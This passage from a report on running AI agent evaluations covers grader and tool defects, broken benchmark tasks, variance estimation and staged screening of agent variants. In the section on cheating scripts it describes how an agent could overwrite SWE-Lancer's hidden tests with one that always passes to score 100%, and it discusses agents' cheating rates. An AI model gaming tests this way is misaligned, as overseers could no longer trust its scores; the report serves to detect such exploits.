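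Scripts can also test whether each tool behaves as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) turned the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks into machine-checkable rules. For most of the tools, a program then started a fresh environment and recorded its state before and after calling the tool. The researchers confirmed seven defects. One tool in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, adds mobile data to a phone line, and its description says it checks that the line is active. When the program called it on a suspended line, the tool added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. Someone had commented out the code that enforces the check.

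The reference-solution check would have missed this defect because none of the benchmark's reference solutions reaches it. An agent that explores more widely may still reach it.

They found a different problem in MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated medical records. When an agent sends a change to a record, the software returns a success message but doesn't change the record. The developers documented this simplification in their paper but not in anything the agent reads. The grader relies on the same message, so the score measures whether the agent sent the expected request.

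Another kind of script checks whether an agent could pass by cheating. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the hidden tests were in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that replacing these tests with one that always passes gives a score of 100%. A team can run one such script for each shortcut it can think of, and every script should fail the benchmark's tasks.

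### Re-grading recorded episodes

The team can regrade episodes from a pilot or an earlier study without paying for new ones. If the same episode record passes one grading and fails another, the grader is adding noise that the within-task variance σ² would otherwise include. Regrading is free when the grader is a program and costs only the price of grading when it is a model.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a more serious fault, which appeared when Chen re-graded 4,320 episodes of τ-bench. The benchmark's grader computes the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, and it never restores the state the agent left. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's software scored each episode again after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution's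 final state with itself.

The original labels recorded 4,194 episodes with a correct database. Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database and found 2,883 such episodes. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by between 24 and 34 points, which changed which agent ranked first. Because the drop varied between agents, the fault could distort a comparison between two arms by up to 10 points, more than the smallest difference that many of the designs in the previous section can detect.

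The replay needed no model calls, while rerunning 4,320 episodes would cost about $7,900 at the Princeton leaderboard's average of $1.84 per episode. An empty attempt would probably have exposed the fault even earlier, since it too would have passed the database check. But it would have had to go through the whole pipeline, because the grader returns the right answer when run on its own. Teams should therefore run their reference and empty attempts through the same pipeline as the paid episodes.

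Chen drew three general rules from the lesson: grading must leave the state unchanged, grading twice must give the same verdict, and the order of grading must not matter. These rules are easy to test when the software can create a fresh environment and snapshot its state. Chen could not apply the method to a second benchmark because that benchmark's framework did not meet the method's requirements.

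Replay is possible only if the team kept the tool calls as well as the scores. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends keeping full logs with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It formally excludes agent evaluations but says that many of its practices apply to them.

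### The requests that the model receives

An agent framework sends the model a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as user or tool. A template then turns the list into one sequence of tokens. Errors at this stage seldom stop an episode, but the model receives a somewhat different prompt from the one the team intended.

In Nguyen's first set-up, the agent framework gave tool results the role "tool_responses" instead of "tool" because the model's name on the server contained "gemma4". Episodes still ran and received scores as usual. The agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two runs with this set-up, and 4 in each of two runs in the competition's hosted environment, so the scores did not reveal the error. Token counts revealed it, because prompts rebuilt with the wrong role matched the server's count on 106 of 114 calls, while prompts rebuilt with the right role matched on none.

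A mock server can catch configuration errors before any model runs. It accepts requests as the real server would, returns scripted replies and saves the requests. A program then checks the saved roles, tool descriptions, sampling settings and exact tokens after the template is applied against the intended configuration. The program can also search the saved requests for benchmark answers, which could have found the leaked τ-bench examples that cost Kapoor and colleagues $1,000.

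Nguyen also tested whether such prompt errors matter, using 231 tasks and 4,620 episodes. None of the four errors tested detectably changed the small model's success rate. The largest estimated loss was 2.1 points, though the data could not rule out a loss of 5.1 points. The error with that largest estimated loss removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt. It also raised output from about 7,700 tokens per episode to 14,400, so a team with this fault could have reported a badly wrong cost even though its score was roughly correct.

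Testing against a mock server cannot reveal faults on the provider's side. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version by default. To find these faults, the team has to pay for a small run and compare the result with published scores, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

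### Injecting faults to test the checks

A check that never fails may be broken, so the team introduces faults on purpose and counts how many the checks catch. Nguyen made 103 changes to the requests, 85 faulty and 18 harmless, and ran each in four scripted scenarios against a mock server. The intended check caught the fault in 317 of the 325 runs where it applied.

| Check | What it compares with the intended set-up | Faulty runs caught |
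|---|---|---|
| Role | Role given to tool results | 53 of 53 |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings and token limits | 52 of 52 |
| Tools | Tool descriptions | 20 of 20 |
| Shape | Sequence of messages, system text and encoding | 72 of 72 |
| Template, by count | Number of tokens in the prompt | 13 of 21 |
| Template, by token | The tokens themselves | 24 of 24 |
| Thoughts | The model's earlier reasoning | 52 of 52 |
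| Newline | Line break after the reasoning | 12 of 12 |
| Compaction | When the scaffold summarizes the history | 19 of 19 |

All eight misses were template changes that didn't alter the token count, so a team should compare the tokens themselves wherever the server logs them. None of the 72 runs with harmless changes failed a check, although 24 produced a warning.

Chen injected seven kinds of fault into graders, such as passing everything or failing to restore the database. The checks caught 54 of 57 variants. Bellibatlu and colleagues' tool checker did much worse, missing most of the defects they injected. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, a rule covered the defect but none of the test calls triggered it.

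High catch rates can be misleading because the same people usually write the faults and the checks. A team tends to inject faults it has already thought of, so its checks will probably catch a smaller share of the faults it hasn't thought of.

### Broken tasks that pass

A task can pass its reference and empty-attempt checks and still be unfair. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came from the same code changes as the reference solutions, so the reference passes even when the tests require something the task description doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The reference solution defines it, but the task description doesn't give its name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

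OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind the benchmark's withdrawal. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description. These percentages apply to the hard tasks audited, not to the whole benchmark.

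OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). They found tests that were too strict, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

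Broken tasks waste money and can bias a comparison. If neither arm can pass 30 of 100 tasks, a 10-point advantage on the other 70 shrinks to 7 points overall. But a model trained on the solution may pass a task that is nearly impossible for others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

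Finding these faults takes judgment from a person or a model, and someone still has to confirm what a model flags. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a model-based system that compares a task's instructions, solution and grader. The system audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, and on another benchmark it found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. On a set that experts had already reviewed, it matched 83.3% of the problems they had identified.

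Deterministic checks cannot show that a grader accepts every unusual correct answer, because the team can test only the answers it thinks of. They also cannot show that a task measures the intended ability. For example, the Django task that GPT-5.2 solved from memory might pass every check described here and still reward recall over programming skill.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when it costs less than the spending it can be expected to save:

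**cost of the check < probability of the fault × spending the fault would spoil**

If the check catches only some faults of that kind, the right-hand side should be multiplied by the share it catches.

The $1,840 study from the first section has two arms, 100 tasks and five repeats. If an engineer needs two hours at $60 an hour to set up the reference and empty attempts, checking the grader costs about $120. Grading those 200 attempts takes about half an hour of machine time, at roughly ten seconds each, as in Nguyen's record. If there is a 10% chance of a grader fault that would spoil the whole study, the expected loss is $184, so the check is worth running. It breaks even at a probability of 6.5%. For a benchmark that nobody has audited, 10% may be too low, since Zhu and colleagues found grading faults in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

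The same rule applies to single tasks. Each task in this study uses ten episodes, which cost $18.40 in total. A model-based audit at $0.60 per task, the price given in the first section, saves money if more than 3.3% of tasks are broken and the audit finds them. If about 30% of tasks are broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, the expected waste is $5.52 per task. With a model that costs $0.04 per episode, all ten episodes cost $0.40, which is less than the price of the audit.

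That last result includes only the evaluation budget. If a wrong score could lead the company to deploy the worse agent, the team should add the cost of that mistake to the spending at risk, and even a $40 study may justify two hours of an engineer's time. The team can also reuse the scripts, which spreads their cost over later studies on the same benchmark.

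## Using a cheap model to estimate variance and power

Once the grader and the prompts work, a team still needs values for σ² and τ² to choose the number of tasks and repeats. Scripted agents can't provide these values because a script does the same thing every time. Repeats on the frontier model (the expensive, highly capable model being studied) would provide them, but they account for most of the study's cost. A cheaper shortcut is to run the whole pipeline with a small model, measure the variances there, and put them into the sample-size formula.

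The thousand-episode study in the first section costs $40 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1,840 at the Princeton leaderboard's average. Nguyen ran Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, at about 250 episodes an hour on one RTX 5090 graphics card.

A small model's results on pipeline faults, the number of turns, parsing failures and how strongly tasks from one source resemble each other might also hold for a frontier model. The effect size, the set of tasks with uncertain outcomes, rare behaviours and the cost of an episode are less likely to carry over, because they all depend on what the model can do. Variance, which the team most wants to estimate, falls between the two groups.

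### Noise depends on the success rate

Let m be an arm's average success probability. The within-task variance σ² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. If d is that variance as a share of m(1 − m), then

**σ² = m(1 − m)(1 − d)**

This d is the intraclass correlation from the section on sample size. It is 0 when every task has the same success probability and 1 when repeats of the same task never differ.

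Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, derive the expression from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its parameters are mκ and (1 − m)κ, where κ = (1 − d)/d. The expression holds for any distribution, but the beta also gives the planner a full distribution of success probabilities to simulate from. If m is 20% and d is 0.6, for example, nearly half the tasks have a success probability below 1%.

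Suppose a team plans to compare two arms on 200 tasks. The smallest effect it cares about is 5 points, and τ² is 0.01. The team runs a pilot with a small model that passes 20% of the time. The next table assumes that d is 0.6 for every model.

| Model | Success rate | σ² | Repeats needed for 80% power | Power with 3 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 0.064 | 3 | 87% |
| Frontier model | 50% | 0.10 | 4 | 72% |
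| Frontier model, easier tasks | 90% | 0.036 | 2 | 97% |

Based on the small model's variance, the team would choose three repeats and expect 87% power. If the frontier model passes half the time, the true power is 72%. A fourth repeat would raise it to 82% but require 400 more episodes, which would cost $736 at the leaderboard's average. If the frontier model passes 90% of the time, the small model's variance leads the team to underestimate power and pay for 400 episodes it doesn't need.

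A team that knows roughly how often the frontier model will pass, perhaps from published scores, can correct for this by multiplying the small model's σ² by the ratio of the frontier model's m(1 − m) to the small model's. In the example, that gives 0.064 × 0.25/0.16 = 0.10, which is the correct value. The correction works only if both models have the same d.

### Does d stay the same?

None of the variance studies described so far was designed to test whether a small model's variance predicts a frontier model's. A direct test would run both models in the same scaffold on the same tasks, with perhaps ten repeats each. The best substitute comes from Mustahsan and colleagues, who also ran several models 64 times each on a sample of 50 GAIA questions and on their 50 FRAMES questions. In the table, d is their intraclass correlation, and σ² is calculated from d and the between-task variance.

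| Model | GAIA success | d | σ² | FRAMES success | d | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 0.75 | 0.063 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.089 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 0.76 | 0.059 | 66% | 0.69 | 0.070 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 32% | 0.74 | 0.058 | 68% | 0.66 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 0.77 | 0.053 | 62% | 0.71 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 0.70 | 0.053 | 45% | 0.66 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 0.67 | 0.056 | 64% | 0.74 | 0.063 |
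| Qwen3-235B | 13% | 0.74 | 0.030 | 34% | – | – |

(Qwen's FRAMES entries are blank because the published figures imply a total variance of 0.27, more than a pass/fail outcome can have. The OpenAI and Claude models in the table had web search and the others did not, so some of the differences come from tools.)

The correction works well on GAIA. Rescaling Qwen's σ² for the success rate gives 0.065 for GPT-5, close to the measured 0.063, while copying it unchanged would give less than half the measured value. The correction fails on FRAMES because GPT-5's d is far below the other models'. Copying GPT-4o's σ² to GPT-5 gives 0.063, below the measured 0.089, and rescaling it makes the estimate worse, at 0.047. A team that sized the example's 200-task study from GPT-4o's FRAMES variance would choose three repeats and expect 87% power, but would get 76% with GPT-5's variance.

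Claude 4.5 Haiku and Sonnet are the closest example here of using a cheap model as a proxy for a more expensive one from the same family. Their variances are within about 10% of each other on both benchmarks, but so are their values of m(1 − m), which makes this an easy test of the proxy. With fifty questions, each σ² also has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so part of the FRAMES gap may be chance.

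A small model's variance can be higher or lower than a larger model's, even within one benchmark. On GAIA's easiest level, GPT-4o had higher within-task variance than GPT-5, but on the hardest level it had less than half as much. So a planner can't safely use the small model's variance as an upper or lower limit for the larger model's.

The 60,000-episode study of SWE-bench Verified shows how much these differences can affect cost. Qwen3-32B's score in the minimal scaffold, nano-agent, had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point difference on the same tasks takes 8 runs per arm. Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points in the same scaffold, which requires 19 runs per arm. Using only 8 for Devstral-2 would give about 44% power. Each standard deviation comes from only ten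 runs, so the gap between them may be partly due to chance.

Comparing consistency within tasks is more informative. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold passed 53% of tasks at least once and 16% every time, so its outcomes were mixed on about 37% of tasks, compared with 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. The two arms had nearly the same m(1 − m), so the gap comes from d. Consistency depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Allowing Devstral-2 five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks it passed by 12.7 points in nano-agent, and by 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. A cheap pilot should therefore at least use the same scaffold as the frontier run.

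### Floors and ceilings

A small model fails many agent tasks on every attempt, and these tasks add zero to its σ². Those failures don't show whether the frontier model would always pass such a task, always fail it, or pass it half the time.

This floor effect was severe in Nguyen's record. Across all the experiments with Gemma 4 E4B on the main workstation, the agents attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and never solved 59% of them. In eight runs on one set of 128 tasks, the unchanged agent failed 83 tasks every time, passed 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35, which produced all of its measured run-to-run noise. Its σ² is about 0.053 and its d is about 0.66. The 83 tasks it always failed, nearly two thirds of the set, gave no information about how noisy a stronger model would be on them.

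The small model may still be able to solve a task it has never solved. If it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. But a larger model does solve some tasks that the small one doesn't. On 26 tasks that Nguyen ran with both E4B and the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the small model solved 5 at least once and the large one solved 11, including all 5.

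In an extreme case the measured variance is zero. Shen and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per question from six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. On 19 graduate-level biology questions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave either 1,024 right answers or 1,024 wrong ones to every question. A planner who copied its variance would conclude that repeats are pointless for any model. (These were single answers, not agent episodes, which have more chances to diverge.)

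If the pilot model hits a ceiling, passing nearly everything, its variance is also near zero, and a weaker arm in the real study would be noisier. Piloting only on tasks the small model can sometimes solve avoids a floor but can introduce a ceiling for the frontier model, which may always pass those tasks. It is better to choose a pilot model with a success rate close to the one expected in the main run, even if it costs more.

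Tasks that the small model can't solve dilute any difference between the arms, just as broken tasks do. So a new prompt that shows no gain with the small model may still help the frontier model.

### Faults, formats, turns and sources

The best reason to run a small model is to find faults in the evaluation setup. A broken sandbox or faulty grader affects every model, and a live model sometimes exposes faults that a scripted agent would not. In Nguyen's early runs, one agent handed each task to a second agent that wrote the code. When the second agent ended on a malformed tool call, the first submitted an empty patch. Small models probably make more malformed calls, so they should be good at finding this kind of fault.

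Faults in the path between the scaffold and the model are less likely to carry over from one model to another. The wrong role label on tool results, described in the previous section, appeared because the model's name contained "gemma4", so a pilot with another company's model would not have revealed it. The team therefore has to repeat the request checks when it switches to the frontier model.

Parsing failures, in which the software can't extract an answer from the model's reply, vary widely between models. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked language models to choose among five fictional doctors and reply in a fixed format. Even after up to two retries, Mistral 7B failed to produce a usable reply 32% of the time in one test condition, while GPT-4o-mini never failed in any. DeepSeek-R1 7B failed every time in a pilot because its reasoning used up the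 output limit before it reached the answer. Four Claude models had no failures in 200 trials, although they ran in a different set-up with one retry. A small model's failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of a frontier model's. The cause of a failure may still be worth fixing, since an output limit that is too low can also cut off a frontier model that reasons at length.

Turn counts also differed between the small and large models in Nguyen's experiments. A public single-agent configuration made about 18 tool calls per episode with the 31B model, and a version adapted for E4B made about 9, though on different tasks from the same collection. In the first section's example of a growing history, an episode uses 162,000 input tokens over 9 turns and 486,000 over 18. A budget based on the small model's turns would therefore be too low by a factor of three, even at the same price per token.

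The small model, E4B, also hit the time limit in only 0.3% of its episodes, compared with 12.6% for the 31B model, though the two ran on different tasks and hardware. E4B usually failed by submitting a wrong fix after about a minute and a half. A team that set its limits from a pilot with E4B could cut off a frontier model while it was still making progress.

Rare behaviours are harder still to forecast. An agent can cheat in the way described for SWE-Lancer only if it finds a password-protected archive and knows how to overwrite it, and a small model may lack the skill. A hundred episodes without cheating from a small model therefore don't set an upper limit on a frontier model's cheating rate. Even if the frontier model itself ran a hundred episodes without cheating, a rate of up to 3% would remain plausible.

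The evidence that clustering carries over between models is stronger. The sources of the tasks don't change with the model, and in Qiu's experiments a design effect estimated from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified gave accurate intervals for other submissions. That result applies to the scores of single arms, whereas clustering in a comparison depends on which tasks the change between the arms helps. One of Nguyen's modified agents gained the equivalent of 5.25 tasks overall, and three repositories with 27 of the 128 tasks accounted for 4.25 of that gain. A different modification could concentrate its gains in other repositories.

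### Why the pilot's effect size should not set the sample size

A small-model pilot also estimates the difference between the arms, but using that estimate as δ in the sample-size formula is a mistake for two reasons.

First, the effect may not carry over from the cheap model to others. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures raised Qwen3-32B's score from 16.4% to 23.9% and DeepSWE-preview's from 31.4% to 34.4%, but lowered Devstral-2's from 63.5% to 34.9%. These are averages over ten runs of 500 tasks, so run-to-run noise can't explain the reversal. A team that used Qwen as its cheap model would have picked the scaffold that lowers Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points.

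The second reason applies even if the pilot uses the frontier model. Suppose the true gain is 5 points, and the pilot runs each arm once on 50 tasks. With the variances from the sample-size section, the standard error is about 7 points, larger than the effect. About a quarter of such pilots will show a gain of 10 points or more. A study sized to detect 10 points has a quarter of the episodes needed to detect 5, and about 29% power to detect the true gain. Another quarter of the pilots will show no gain or a loss, and the team may abandon a better arm. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations for Study Proposals* (Kraemer et al., 2006) warns clinical researchers of both outcomes.

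Selecting pilots by their results adds to the problem. If the team goes ahead only when the pilot shows a gain, the pilots it follows up will show an average gain of about 8 points, when the true gain is 5. Albers and Lakens call this follow-up bias in their 2018 paper *When Power Analyses Based on Pilot Data Are Biased*. If the team requires the pilot result to be statistically significant, the average rises to about 17 points, more than three times the true gain. Gelman and Carlin's 2014 paper *Beyond Power Calculations* calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. A main study sized for a 17-point gain would have about a 13% chance of detecting the true 5-point gain.

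Choosing the best of several variants has the same effect. Nguyen took the top variant from each of three small comparisons and reran it on new tasks.

| Lead in the small comparison | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|
| +6.2 points, best of five variants | −0.35 points |
| +1.0 points, best of two | −0.39 points |
| +5.2 points, best of two | +4.10 points |

Nguyen estimates that the best of five variants would lead by 2.4 points on average even if all five were identical to the baseline. The lead shrank in all three cases, but three cases are too few to establish how much a typical lead shrinks.

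### Planning when the variance is uncertain

Power calculations should use the smallest effect of interest instead of the pilot's estimate. The smallest effect of interest depends on the decision the team has to make, so noise in the pilot can't inflate it. Sometimes the budget is too small to detect an effect of that size. Gillani and Baig set a threshold of 1.5 percentage points for the influence of a doctor's gender or ethnicity on a recommendation. Their simulations showed that no single model would give enough precision for effects of a plausible size, so they made the average over all their models the main result, which let them detect differences below 1 percentage point. That average gives a precise estimate for the group of models, but not for any one of them.

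The planner can use a high but plausible value of σ² instead of the small model's estimate. Using the maximum for a pass/fail outcome, 0.25, would require ten repeats in the 200-task example, or 4,000 episodes, which is very wasteful if the real value is 0.10. It is better to calculate σ² from the expected success rate and the lowest d seen on similar work. At 50% success and GPT-5's d of 0.50 on FRAMES, σ² is about 0.13. The next table gives the power to detect a 5-point difference on 200 tasks under several assumptions, with costs at $1.84 per episode.

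| Repeats | Cost | σ² = 0.064, τ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.10, τ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.13, τ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.13, τ² = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,208 | 87% | 72% | 62% | 54% |
| 4 | $2,944 | 93% | 82% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | $3,680 | 96% | 89% | 81% | 69% |
| 8 | $5,888 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 81% |

Five repeats seem reasonable unless τ² is much larger than expected, in which case adding tasks would help more than adding repeats.

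The formula behind this table assumes independent tasks and a simple test, but a simulation can include tasks that share a source, failed episodes and the team's planned decision rule. The simulation draws each task's success probability in the first arm from a beta distribution, then adds a difference with mean δ and variance τ² to get the probability in the second arm. It generates k pass/fail results per task in each arm and applies the planned test. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of simulated studies that detect the difference estimates the power. Keeping all probabilities between 0 and 1 shrinks the average difference when many tasks have success probabilities near 1, so the planner should check that the average still equals δ.

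Nguyen simulated a decision rule in this way before collecting data. With 200 tasks from 20 repositories, an agent with an evenly spread gain of 5.2 points passed the rule about 90% of the time, while an agent whose gain was confined to four repositories passed 25% of the time. A single power figure would not have shown this dependence on where the gain occurs.

### A short pilot on the frontier model

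The most reliable way to estimate the frontier model's variance is to run that model a few times. Two runs per task are enough, because two runs of the same arm on task i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). We can therefore estimate σ² as half the share of pairs that disagree.

Suppose the team draws 40 of its 200 tasks at random and runs both arms twice on each. That takes 160 episodes and costs $294. If the two runs disagree in 16 of the 80 pairs, the estimate of σ² is 0.10. This estimate is rough, and a one-sided 80% upper limit is about 0.13 if the planner cautiously counts only the 40 tasks as independent. In the table above, the planner would need five repeats at 0.13, compared with four at 0.10.

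The team can do all this without looking at the difference between the arms. Medical researchers call this approach blinded sample-size re-estimation. The team writes a program that reports only the pooled σ², the number of infrastructure failures and the cost per episode. The team decides beforehand when to run the program, how the result will change the number of repeats, and the maximum number of repeats. Because the choice of sample size doesn't depend on which arm is ahead, the 160 pilot episodes can count towards the final result, so the pilot adds almost nothing to the total cost. If the pilot exposes a fault and the team changes an arm, it has to discard that arm's earlier episodes because they came from a different version.

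A pilot of this size can't estimate τ² precisely. In this example, the variance of the measured differences across tasks would be about 0.11, of which only 0.01 is τ². With 40 tasks, the standard error of that variance is about 0.025. The planner should therefore keep a range of values for τ², as in the table. The program can still average the squared differences across tasks to check for a very large τ² without revealing which arm leads. This average also includes the square of the mean effect, but a 5-point effect adds only 0.0025.

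The pilot also has to run under the same conditions as the main study. Gillani and Baig had no API access, so they collected 50 choices from each of four Claude models inside a coding tool. They used these to predict the models' answers to all 3,024 choices in the main design. They archived the predictions but had not yet been able to run the full set to grade them. If the predictions match the full run poorly, it would be hard to tell whether the small number of choices or the different set-up was the cause.

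## Screening in stages before the expensive comparison

A team often has ten ideas for a better prompt or scaffold but only enough money for one proper comparison. A pilot that sizes a two-arm comparison is useful only once the team knows which two arms to compare. A staged funnel gives every arm a few cheap episodes, then spends more on the arms that a rule promotes. Each stage before the last is a screen, a cheap comparison that decides which arms advance. The last stage is the confirmatory run, and the team fixes its hypothesis, size, tasks and analysis before it produces any outcomes.

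Staged screening of language models goes back to Flash-HELM (2023), which Perlitz and colleagues designed to cut the cost of Stanford's HELM comparison. It scores a new model on a small sample of questions and adds more only if the model ranks near the top, since few people need the exact order of the weakest models.

Successive halving, an older method from machine learning, follows a fixed schedule. It divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the arms after each round. With eight arms and 2,400 episodes, there are three rounds of 800, so each surviving arm gets 100 episodes, then 200, then 400. The method needs no variance estimate, but it drops half the arms even when they are all equally good. A funnel, by contrast, can use any promotion rule, including one that promotes every arm or none.

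Multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials compare several treatments with one shared control and drop those that look unpromising at planned interim analyses. Data from the early stages still count in the final result, so statisticians calculate the thresholds for all stages together to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the planned level. A staged agent evaluation that reuses its early episodes without this calculation may exceed that rate.

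### What a funnel costs and what it loses

The cost of a funnel is the sum over its stages:

**total cost = Σ (arms in the stage × tasks × repeats × cost per episode)**

A real improvement has to survive every stage, so its chances multiply. If it passes the first screen with probability 0.9, the second with 0.8 and the confirmatory run with 0.8, it has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58% chance of being found. To reach 80% overall, each of the three stages would need about 93%. (The multiplication assumes that each stage uses new data.)

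Suppose a screen promotes every arm whose measured gain over the unchanged baseline exceeds a threshold t. If s is the standard error of the measured gain, an arm with a true gain of δ passes with probability Φ((δ − t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies this to ten changed arms and a baseline. One change adds 5 points and the other nine have no effect. The variances are σ² = 0.10 and τ² = 0.01, and an episode costs $1.84, the Princeton leaderboard's average.

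| Stage | Arms, with baseline | Tasks × repeats | Cost | Required gain | 5-point gain passes | Useless change passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 11 | 50 × 2 | $2,024 | above −1 point | 90% | 58% |
| Second screen | about 7 | 100 × 2 | $2,576 | above 2.2 points | 80% | 25% |
| Confirmatory run | about 3 | 200 × 4 | $4,416 | significant at 5% | 82% | 2.5% |

Running all eleven arms at the size of the last stage would cost $16,200 and find the good change 82% of the time. The funnel costs about $9,000 but finds it only 59% of the time. Spreading the funnel's 4,900 episodes evenly over the eleven arms would find the good change about as often as the funnel does, but would produce about seven times as many false discoveries, because all nine useless changes would get a final test.

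Funnels save much more when most arms are bad. If the nine other changes each lowered the score by 10 points, each would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first screen, and the whole study would cost about $5,700. Whether a funnel is worth using therefore depends on how much the arms differ, which the team may not know until it has run the first screen.

### Why the leader looks better than it is

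If several arms are equally good, the one that scores highest will usually have had good luck, so its measured score will be too high on average (selection bias, or the winner's curse).

The bias grows with the number of arms and the noise in each arm's score. For equally good arms with independent, normally distributed errors, the leader's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two arms, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty. The baseline's own error averages to zero, so the leader's score also exceeds that of an equally good baseline by these amounts on average.

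In any one screen, error in the baseline's score affects every variant's measured lead. If the baseline has an unlucky run, all the variants look like improvements. A screen in which every variant beats the baseline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Three attempts to improve one agent

The three small comparisons in the previous section came from three programmes in which Nguyen tried to improve an agent based on Gemma 4 E4B. The first changed the prompt, except in one of its five variants, which changed a limit on reasoning tokens. The second changed how the agent edits files, and the third added a step carried out by a sub-agent.

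The second and third programmes began with pilots to find builds that didn't work, using one run on each of 15 or 16 tasks. For the screen, every programme ran its variants and the baseline on the same 48 tasks, with two repeats per task. The variant with the most solved runs became the candidate. Nguyen fixed the tasks and the pass rule for the confirmation before running it. The confirmation compared the candidate with the baseline on tasks from outside the screen, with four repeats.

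| | Prompt | File editing | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants screened | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved in the screen, leader and baseline | 25 and 19 of 96 | 22 and 21 of 96 | 25 and 20 of 96 |
| Lead in the screen | +6.2 points | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| Chance of such a lead if all arms are equal | 9% | 59% | 10% |
| Tasks in the confirmation | 72 | 128 | 128 |
| Solved in the confirmation, candidate and baseline | 62 and 63 of 288 | 101 and 103 of 512 | 118 and 97 of 512 |
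| Gain on new tasks | −0.35 points | −0.39 | +4.10 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Episodes, including pilots | 1,152 | 1,402 | 1,360 |

None of the candidates met the pass rule, which required a gain of at least 3.45 points and a p-value of at most 0.025, along with conditions on repositories, running time and infrastructure failures.

Pilot results were weak predictors of screen results. In the file-editing programme, the build that did best in the pilot, solving 7 of 15 tasks, did worse than the baseline in the screen. All five variants beat the baseline in the first screen, but the baseline had only 19 solved runs there, compared with 21 and 20 in the two later screens.

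The sub-agent candidate is the hardest to judge. It solved 21 more runs than the baseline, which is 2.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, so it probably is better on those 128 tasks. The pass rule required evidence that the gain would hold in other repositories, and that evidence was too weak. Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a confirmation of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time, so failing the rule does not show that the change is useless. A new test would need tasks that no earlier experiment had used, because Nguyen designed this candidate after seeing the previous result on the same 128 tasks.

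Earlier work with the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 had a similar outcome. A design with a separate coding agent led the public configuration by 20 solved tasks to 17 on the first 30 tasks, then trailed it by 19 to 20 on the next 40. (Nguyen had revised the design in between, so this was not a clean repeat.)

### What a screen can decide

From six baseline runs on each of the 48 tasks, Nguyen estimates that one arm's screen score has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. This noise alone gives the best of five identical variants an expected lead of 2.4 points, the figure in the previous section, and the better of two a lead of 1.2 points. The difference between two arms has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Nguyen considers it necessary to reduce this to about 1 point to rank variants, which would take roughly 830 runs per arm. For five variants and a baseline, that is nearly 5,000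 runs, about five times as many as in the largest confirmation.

Nguyen concludes that a screen should be small and cheap, and should be used to filter out broken builds and break ties among the rest. In Nguyen's view, the number of confirmations limits what a team can learn, because each one uses up tasks. The project had already used 479 of the 579 validated tasks in the pool.
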